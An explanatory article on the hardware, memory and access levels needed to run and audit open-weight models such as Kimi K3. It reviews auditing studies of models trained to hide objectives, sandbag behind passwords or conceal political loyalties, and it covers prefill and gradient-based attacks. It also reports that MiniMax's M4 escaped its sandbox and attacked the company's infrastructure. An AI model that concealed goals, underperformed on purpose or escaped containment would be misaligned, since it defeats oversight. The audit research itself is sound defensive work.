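# Compute for running and auditing open-weight models: local GPUs, rented hardware and hosted endpoints

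## Open-weight models, audits and the places a model can run

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) has billions or trillions of them. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. According to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), customers can use Amazon's Nova models only through its cloud service, while its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, can also be downloaded.

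Anyone with a model's weights can run it without the developer's involvement, and can record and alter its internal calculations. This requires graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and the largest models need more of them than most research groups own. Many researchers therefore send questions over the internet to a copy that a company runs, and work with the text it returns.

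### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. K3 can serve as the example because its model card, *Kimi K3*, also gives the model's other dimensions.

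When K3 processes the prompt "The capital of France is", a lookup table called the embedding turns each token, including the final "is", into a vector of 7,168 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that each of K3's 93 layers reads from and adds to. If x is the vector that reaches one part of a layer, and f is the calculation in that part, then the next part receives x + f(x).

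A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The layer then compares the query for "is" with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its token's share. In some layer, "France" might get most of the total. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

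After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software draws a token from this distribution, probably "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. Some services return the logarithm of a token's probability, called its log probability or logprob, along with the text.

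The embedding table and the matrices are weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the vectors the model computes inside its layers while processing a token, including the state of the residual stream after each layer. They are specific to one text, and ordinary software discards them once the next step has used them.

Keys and values are an exception, because the model uses them again for every later token. The software keeps them in the KV cache, which in most attention designs grows with the length of the text. The cache can take up so much memory that developers redesign attention to shrink it. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. The December 2026 model M4, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, has a new attention mechanism that needs a quarter of the previous version's cache per token, and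 companion software moves most of the remaining cache from the chip's fast memory to solid-state drives.

Generating text only runs the network forwards, which produces no gradients. To get gradients, an auditor picks one number at the end of the calculation, such as the log probability of "Paris", and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. The gradients measure how much that number would change after a tiny change in any one weight or activation. Developers use gradients to train models. An auditor can use them to train the model a little further (fine-tuning) or to search for a prompt that triggers a particular output. The backward pass needs activations from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them.

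In the standard design, each layer's output is added to the running total with equal weight, so any single layer's share shrinks as layers are added. According to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, K3 instead groups its layers into blocks and learns how heavily to draw on the output of each earlier block. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one while using 20 percent less training compute. Tools for studying model internals that assume a plain running sum may need changes before they work on K3.

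### What a download contains

A downloadable model's files are called its checkpoint. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights, hosts a copy of K3 with 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the same size for Moonshot's own upload on 27 July, the day the weights came out. Nearly all of the total is in 96 numbered weight files, most about 17 gigabytes each. The other files are a licence, a 7-kilobyte configuration file and some short Python programs that prepare text and images for the model.

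Running a checkpoint requires an inference engine, such as the free programs vLLM and SGLang, which loads the weights onto the GPUs and carries out the calculation. A checkpoint usually doesn't include the filters and standing instructions that a company adds to its own chatbot, so the same weights may behave differently at home and on the developer's website.

Chat models are trained with special markers around each speaker's turn, and many checkpoints include a template file that inserts them. K3 has no such file. According to Hugging Face's *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template (transformers + llama.cpp)*, the rules for the markers are in one of the Python files instead. A company that hosts K3 handles the markers for its customers, but an auditor who runs the model alone and gets them wrong is testing it on input in a format it wasn't trained on.

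### Dense models and mixtures of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running K3 faster, describes how K3's router selects experts and combines their outputs. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get 896 scores, one per expert, and adds a correction to each. It selects the 16 experts with the highest totals and combines their outputs in proportion to their uncorrected scores. Two shared experts also process every token.

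Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts, based on the dimensions in that paper. Each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million weights. There are 896 experts in each of the 92 layers that have them, for a total of 2.72 trillion weights, about 97 percent of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. A single token uses fewer than 2 percent of these experts. Those experts, together with attention and the other parts that every token passes through, account for K3's 104 billion active parameters.

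*When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) describes the general appeal of this design, which lets a developer add parameters while keeping the computation per input under control. All the experts must still be stored and available, because the next token may need any of them. When K3 is spread over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 112 complete experts for each mixture-of-experts layer.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that each expert has a job an auditor could identify. In the simplified statistical model it analyses, experts that make similar predictions on the same inputs can trade off against each other, so the individual experts may be hard to identify even when the mixture as a whole is accurate.

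### What an audit is

An audit is a structured examination of a model's behaviour or internals to answer a question about its safety, honesty or capabilities. Some audits need only text. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets small problems or unclear instructions. To measure how often this happens, an auditor could write 200 office tasks with one ambiguity in each, connect the model to a simulated email account and count the runs in which it acts without asking. A second round with explicit limits in the instructions would test Moonshot's recommended remedy.

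This audit needs only the transcripts, so any copy of the model will do. However, K3 is meant to receive its own earlier reasoning back at every turn, and Moonshot warns that its output may become highly unstable otherwise. If the test software drops that reasoning, the audit would measure the effects of a software fault.

Other audits need activations, the vectors computed in the middle of the network, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide. If a model sends an email and later denies it, for example, the transcript proves that the denial is false but not whether the model lost track of the event or is concealing it. To investigate, the auditor could collect activations from a few hundred honest answers and a few hundred given under instructions to deceive, then train a probe (a small classifier) to tell the two groups apart. After checking the probe on fresh examples,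 the auditor would apply it to the denial. A high score would be evidence of deception but not proof, since the probe may have learned to detect only traces of the instruction to deceive.

### Where a model can run

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to own the machine, which gives them full control over it but also leaves them to solve any problems. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* describes running a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The model fitted because its compressed weights take up about 17 gigabytes. But with one popular program, llama.cpp, the card took roughly 30 minutes to produce the first token at long context lengths.

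Rented GPUs sit in a cloud company's data centre. The auditor logs in, copies the checkpoint over and chooses the software, much as on a private machine, and pays for the length of the rental. Renting gives research groups access to hardware that few of them could buy. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for K3 for efficiency, but does not present that figure as a minimum.

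A university or government owns the GPUs in a public research cluster and grants time on them to researchers who apply. The auditor submits jobs to a queue and can work with weights and activations as on rented machines, but must follow the operator's rules on software, running time and project purpose.

A hosted endpoint is a network service that runs a model for many customers at once and charges by the token. The customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with log probabilities. The provider chooses everything else, including the chips, the inference engine and the numerical precision. Bedrock, Amazon's service of this type, offers Ergo on two hardware set-ups under one model name. ABC Money reports that Ergo produces roughly 400 tokens a second in the standard mode and about 2,200 in a faster mode that uses a new Amazon chip.

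With a dedicated endpoint, the provider reserves GPUs for a single customer, who can often choose the checkpoint and may supply a fine-tuned one. Other customers' traffic does not interfere. The chips may be the same as those in a rental, but the provider still operates the software and usually returns text, as a shared endpoint does, so an auditor who needs activations gains little from the reserved GPUs.

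A few research services expose a model's internals. They keep large models loaded on shared GPUs and accept instructions with each prompt to copy or change activations at particular points in the network. Auditors need no GPUs of their own, but they can study only the models the service has loaded and use only the operations it permits.

### How large current models are

Which of these places is practical depends first on the model's size. Qwen3.8-27B, the model in Tom's Hardware's tests, is among the smaller models that people use for serious work. 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) reported its release on 14 August 2026. The model is dense, and in Alibaba's own tests it beat Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus 4.6 Max on some benchmarks for programming and computer use. An auditor with one good graphics card can therefore study a capable system.

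Most larger models are mixtures of experts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model labelled 375B-A23B, a common shorthand for 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active per token. At its release, it ranked first or second among open-weight models on most of the coding and agent benchmarks in the paper. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European model of nearly the same size.

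When Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, it told the press that the model was the largest open-weight model in the world, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, has as many parameters as K3 (2.8 trillion), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). MiniMax's M4 has slightly fewer.

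| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 100% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6% |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5% |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 4% |

As the two middle columns show, a model's total parameter count can differ widely from the number it uses per token. K2-Horizon's model uses fewer parameters per token than Qwen3.8-27B but has 14 times as many to store. K3.1 Pro has about 100 times as many parameters as the Qwen model and uses about four times as many per token. The total is usually the obstacle for an auditor who wants a private copy.

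Developers sometimes offer a model through their own services before they publish its weights. Paying customers could use K3 ten days before its weights appeared, and K3.1 Pro also reached Moonshot's own services first. M4 is at that stage now. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews. During development, M4 broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities.

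An outside auditor can already send that version hacking tasks and record where it fails or refuses. The model's text output alone can't show whether an ability is gone or whether a little more training would bring it back. Someone with the weights and enough GPUs could do that training and find out. For any model, what an auditor can learn likewise depends on where the model runs.

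## Kinds of access and the audits each one permits

Auditors usually describe their access to a model as black-box or white-box. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also read and change activations, compute gradients and modify weights. Many arrangements fall between the two, so the table divides the range into six levels, each adding one ability to those before it.

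| Access | What the auditor can newly do | Audits this first makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Choose the input and read the output | Behavioural tests, interrogation, prefilled answers |
| Log probabilities | See the probability the model gave to particular tokens | Likelihood comparisons between answers, prompts or models |
| Reading activations | Copy the vectors from any layer | Probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders |
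| Changing activations | Overwrite those vectors while the model runs | Steering, patching, adding noise |
| Gradients | Calculate how a tiny change in an input vector, activation or weight would alter a chosen output | Gradient-based search for inputs |
| Changing weights | Train or edit the model | Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities |

Anyone with a model's checkpoint and enough hardware has all six kinds of access. Customers of a network service may get an unusual combination of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which customers could fine-tune through such a service without being able to see its activations. The paper uses "grey-box" for partial access to internals, and "de facto white-box" for a service that lets an auditor run any calculation on a model but not copy its weights.

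### Text and token probabilities

In a behavioural test, the auditor writes inputs, samples outputs and counts how often something happens. A chat window is enough for the simplest tests. An auditor who controls the whole token sequence, including the markers around each speaker's turn, can do more. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's, which may reveal the secret if the model was trained to hide it only when speaking as the assistant. In text completion, the auditor leaves out the markers and gives the model a plain document to continue. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) classifies such methods as black-box because the auditor only supplies and reads tokens,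 though a standard interface may not allow all of them.

Log probabilities show answers that a model could have given but didn't. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who only reads text would need about 10,000 samples to see this once. An interface that reports the log probability of "Sure" would show about −9.2 after a single query, since exp(−9.2) is roughly 0.0001. Hosted endpoints often report only the few most likely tokens, which may not include "Sure". For a longer passage, the auditor adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. Comparing the totals for two sentences that differ only in a person's name is one test for bias.

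An auditor can also compare two models on the same text by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to token v, the divergence is the sum of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)) over the vocabulary, which is zero when the models agree exactly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help that politician. On ordinary chats, the divergence from the original model averaged less than 0.006, partly because the training penalised any difference there. An auditor who compared the models only on everyday text would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

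### Reading and changing activations

A probe, the small classifier that an auditor trains on activations, is usually linear. It multiplies the activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Training finds the w and b that best separate the labelled examples.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores, which gives the model's provisional prediction at that depth. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In one model, the word was "smile", and its probability under the logit lens peaked at around layers 30 to 37 even though it never appeared in the output.

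Sparse autoencoders break an activation into parts that a person may be able to recognise. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of features from a long list, with nearly all of them set to zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used probes on raw activations and on autoencoder features to predict when an AI agent needed to call an outside tool. The probe on raw activations predicted better, but the features gave a reviewer some indication of what had triggered a warning.

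Newer methods describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

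All these methods only read activations, so they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Testing for use requires changing the activations. In patching, the auditor runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, the copied activation carried the difference. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream as the model generates text. A common choice is the average activation on honest answers minus the average on dishonest ones. Fuzzing adds random noise instead, which sometimes disrupts a model's trained tendency to conceal information.

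### Gradients and weights

Gradients let a program search for inputs that make a model fail. The auditor chooses a target, such as the log probability that the model begins a forbidden answer. The backward pass then estimates which token replacements in the prompt would raise that number most. The program tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Auditors can also search for small changes to the activations, which is easier because activations, unlike tokens, can vary continuously.

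An auditor can fine-tune a model to test whether it has abilities it doesn't normally display. The auditor trains it on a few correct solutions to a task, then measures its performance on other examples. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote, publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on queries. They argue for more access, starting from the fact that no auditor can try every possible input. Queries can therefore prove that a failure exists but not that none does. A full understanding of the model's internal calculations could in principle rule out whole classes of failure, but nobody has such an understanding of a large model, and their paper calls scaling up this kind of analysis an open challenge. *From Transparency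 to Accountability and Back* (2024) credits queries with results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

Casper and colleagues also argue that gradients produce stronger attacks. The evidence is good for image models, where a program can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. But they argue that gradient search finds different failures, often triggered by apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were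 strings that researchers had optimised on open-weight models. An auditor with only text access to one model can therefore use gradients from another, though the attack may not transfer.

Another premise is that a model's internals show what information it contains. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of even-handedness than any number of sample conversations. But a classifier may fail because it is poor, and even if it succeeds, the model may not act on the information. In their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

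The case for fine-tuning rests on experiments in which a few harmful examples undid a model's safety training. But fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it didn't have. That makes it harder to tell whether the model was concealing something, but it matters less for judging how dangerous an open-weight release would be, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same training.

Finally, the paper recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These help auditors choose tests and trace faults to their causes, although an auditor may not know what to look for in so much data. Developers of open-weight models often keep this material private, and more hardware can't replace it. The paper also discusses the risk that an audit might leak the weights, which doesn't arise once the developer has published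 them.

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient. Access makes certain audits possible almost by definition, since nobody can train a probe without activations. Whether today's white-box tools help auditors reach more correct conclusions is a separate question that only experiments can settle. Researchers test this by planting a secret in a model and seeing who finds it.

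### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal. During training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal its reasons. Claude also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

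Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The table shows how many hours a team took to discover that the model contained information about the invented errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
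| 4 | Text through an API, no training data | More than 70 | No |

At first sight, this seems to strongly support white-box access. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour, looked through the autoencoder features that became active and found a feature for errors in reward models. The texts that activated it were the planted documents. Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15 percent of the related behaviours.

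But Team 4 lacked both the weights and the training data, and Team 3's success suggests that the data mattered more. Team 3 had the weights but used the model only as a black box. It prefilled the start of a "hidden scratchpad", noticed that the model kept mentioning reward models, and planned to search the training data for such terms. Before it did, a chance search for an invented person's name led it to the documents. The teams also differed in size and background, so the game's results can't be used to rank methods precisely.

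A later check further weakened the case for autoencoders. Marks and colleagues used Team 1's sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ran on a small separate model and needed no access to Claude. One of the planted documents came 20th in the results. But when the input only showed the behaviour, as in a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the search usually failed, while the autoencoder still found the relevant feature.

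In the same follow-up, one prefill attack made the model mention reward models or the training method that uses them in 11 percent of its responses. Text completion exposed key information 11.4 percent of the time. Fuzzing, which requires changing activations, stayed below 1 percent.

No team had the weights without the training data, which is the usual situation in an open-weight audit. The researchers trained the winning autoencoders on the supplied data, including the planted documents, so that result doesn't show how an audit would go without the data. Outside groups can now test this themselves, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a replica of the model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

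Lamerton and Roger's experiments with politically loyal models also suggest that access to training data helps auditors. The researchers tried five black-box techniques, including interrogation and prefill attacks, with 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge. No technique detected the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and the best detection rate with that knowledge was 17 percent. A language model that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted conversations, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box tools, so their result shows a limit of text access but not whether access to activations would overcome it.

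### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that conceals its abilities during a test is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams that the UK AI Security Institute used to study how to detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-parameter Llama models trained to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as piling up double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

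In the first phase, a blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and train deception probes. It was right about only one of the five models, Oak, which it caught. It wrongly suspected all three harmless models and mistakenly named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Changing the prompts was especially misleading, because harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did.

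Activations did contain a useful signal. Probe scores for Cedar were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. This white-box evidence was right, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them and did not reach the right verdict. Its distrust was partly justified, because double negatives set off false alarms and the probe on Oak didn't work at all.

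For the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a task and measured the improvement on the rest. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. The team had run out of time to try the method on hacking tasks. When the researchers later did, one example raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

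That figure also shows how hard it is to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it. The password improved Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35 points may have come from something other than the hidden ability. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions after similar training. Fine-tuning restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, which an auditor needs to measure dangerous abilities. It was less reliable at identifying which models had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform of their own accord.

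### Comparisons across many models

Contests between human teams are slow and produce few results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the researcher time needed for audits in general as a major problem, and newer experiments use AI agents as the auditors. In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in some versions with documents that described it and in others with example conversations, and used a milder and a tougher form of training against confession.

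The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Letting it use prefills, user personas or text completion made almost no difference at first, because it often ignored these options or used them badly. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for each technique, the success rate rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent and was highest with text completion.

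White-box tools had mixed results. On models trained from documents, with the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained from conversations, they made almost no difference. After the tougher training, the agent's success rate was about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, cutting overall success to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

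Results varied widely between models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped with this model, but user persona sampling produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

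Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap". In one model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming questions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. These results may underrate white-box tools, because a more capable agent might have understood the clue. They may also overrate them, because narrow training of this kind can leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

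No black-box or white-box tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on models trained from conversations and then given the tougher training against confession. The best black-box tool also needs an interface that accepts text without chat markers, which an auditor with a private copy of the model always has but one using a hosted chat service may not.

Cywiński and colleagues found a similar ranking with three types of secret: a forbidden word, a coded instruction that the model followed, and the user's gender. The models denied these secrets when asked. A second language model then tried to guess each secret from the techniques' output. Prefilling part of the conversation worked best with all three types. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped consistently, but less.

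Access to a model's internals may add little when an auditor can sample its behaviour thoroughly with queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra examine small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Using only queries, it found a planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two neural networks with no planted flaw, the researchers also gave it the weights. The score for how closely its description matched the network's predictions rose only from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match. These models have 25 inputs, which makes thorough sampling possible. A chatbot accepts any text, so its behaviour is harder to sample, and this is much of the case for examining its internals.

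### Where internals found more

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a clearer success. The method steers a model along a concept, such as a personal characteristic, and measures how much its decisions change. It often indicated substantial bias where a standard black-box test found little. A different black-box test, which changed the input in other ways, then confirmed the risk, so an auditor with access only to text could have found the bias, but only by happening to choose the right test.

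Natural language autoencoders have also helped auditing agents identify hidden motives. According to the website Noqta (2026), agents that had them succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions how far an auditor can rely on such descriptions, which sometimes include invented details. An auditor can catch a misstatement of what the user wrote by checking the transcript, but a false statement about the model's own processing is much harder to catch. Researchers can check a claim about a hidden objective when they planted the objective themselves. For a model in ordinary use, they have no known answer to compare the claim with.

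## How model size translates into memory

A GPU that runs a model needs room for the weights, for the KV cache of every text in progress, and for the software's working space. An auditor can estimate the total before renting or buying anything:

memory = weights + (cache per token × tokens in progress) + overhead

The weights take up most of the memory when texts are short, but the cache can take up more than the weights when texts are very long or hundreds of answers are in progress at once.

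A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes of eight bits each. Many programs write "GB" next to figures that are in gibibytes (GiB), which are 2^30 bytes each and so 7 percent larger. Graphics card labels usually mean gibibytes too, so a card sold as 80 GB has close to 80 GiB. Comparing file sizes in GB with card labels therefore leaves a small margin of safety.

### Weights

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each its weights take up 70 billion × 16 / 8 bytes, or 140 GB. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which reduces the memory in proportion.

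| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 750 GB | 375 GB | 188 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
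| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Google estimates that Gemma 4 31B, one of its open-weight models, needs 69.9 GB of memory at 16 bits, 34.9 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. These figures include a 20 percent allowance for what the software loads besides the weights. At 16 bits, 31 billion parameters take up 62 GB, and adding 20 percent gives 74.4 GB, or 69.3 GiB, so Google's figures are probably in gibibytes.

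### Number formats and real file sizes

Most developers train models in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent sets a number's rough size and the fraction sets its exact value, so BF16 covers a very wide range with two or three significant digits. The most common FP8 format for weights has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. INT4 has no exponent and can represent only the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7.

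Formats this small can't cover the range of values in a weight matrix on their own, so the files also contain scale factors. The software multiplies each stored number by the scale for its group. In MXFP4, the format of K3's experts, a 4-bit number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each group of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale that is a power of two. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.045 rounds to 3/64, or about 0.047.

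The scales add to the file size. A group of 32 MXFP4 numbers shares one 8-bit scale, so it needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. Larger groups reduce this overhead. One FP8 checkpoint on Hugging Face has a single scale for each block of 128 by 128 weights, which adds almost nothing to the file.

Developers also leave some layers unquantized, often in the attention blocks, because rounding errors there may do more damage. This makes the file somewhat larger than its nominal precision suggests. For example, the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B that Tom's Hardware ran averages about five bits per parameter.

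Multiplying parameters by bits per parameter closely matches the checkpoint size listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model has 114.71 billion parameters in its feed-forward layers, nearly all of them in experts stored as MXFP4, and 2.12 billion elsewhere. The feed-forward parameters take 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits each, and the rest take 4.2 GB at 16 bits each. The total is 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB, and the model card lists 60.8 GiB. Counting every parameter at four bits would give only 58.4 GB.

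The same calculation explains K3's 1.56 TB. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, hudabey's conversion of the checkpoint to another file format, says that the model's 2.72 trillion expert parameters are in MXFP4 and the rest are in BF16. The experts take 1.45 TB. The remaining 0.11 TB is enough for about 57 billion parameters at two bytes each, for a total of 2.78 trillion. So K3's file is about 11 percent larger than the 4-bit figure in the table.

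Moonshot trained K3 in MXFP4 from the fine-tuning stage onward and never released a 16-bit version. An auditor could convert the weights to BF16, but this would more than triple the memory needed without restoring any precision. A compressed copy of a model trained at 16 bits is a slightly different model and may behave differently.

### Why a mixture of experts needs memory for all its parameters

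K3's 104 billion active parameters would occupy only 55 GB at 4.25 bits each, but the selection of experts changes from token to token. Software that loaded experts only when needed would have to fetch 16 in each of 92 layers, at about 17.5 MB per expert, or about 26 GB for a single token. A solid-state drive that reads 10 GB a second would take 2.6 seconds per token, or about 43 minutes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. An H100 GPU can read its own memory at 3.35 TB a second, so reading the same amount of data from there would take about 8 milliseconds per token.

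Processing many tokens together makes fetching experts on demand even less useful. If the router spread tokens evenly across experts, a 100-token prompt would use more than 80 percent of the experts in each layer.

The 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in Google's Gemma 4 family activates only 4 billion parameters per token. Google estimates that it still needs 57.7 GB of memory at 16 bits, nearly as much as the family's dense 31-billion-parameter model.

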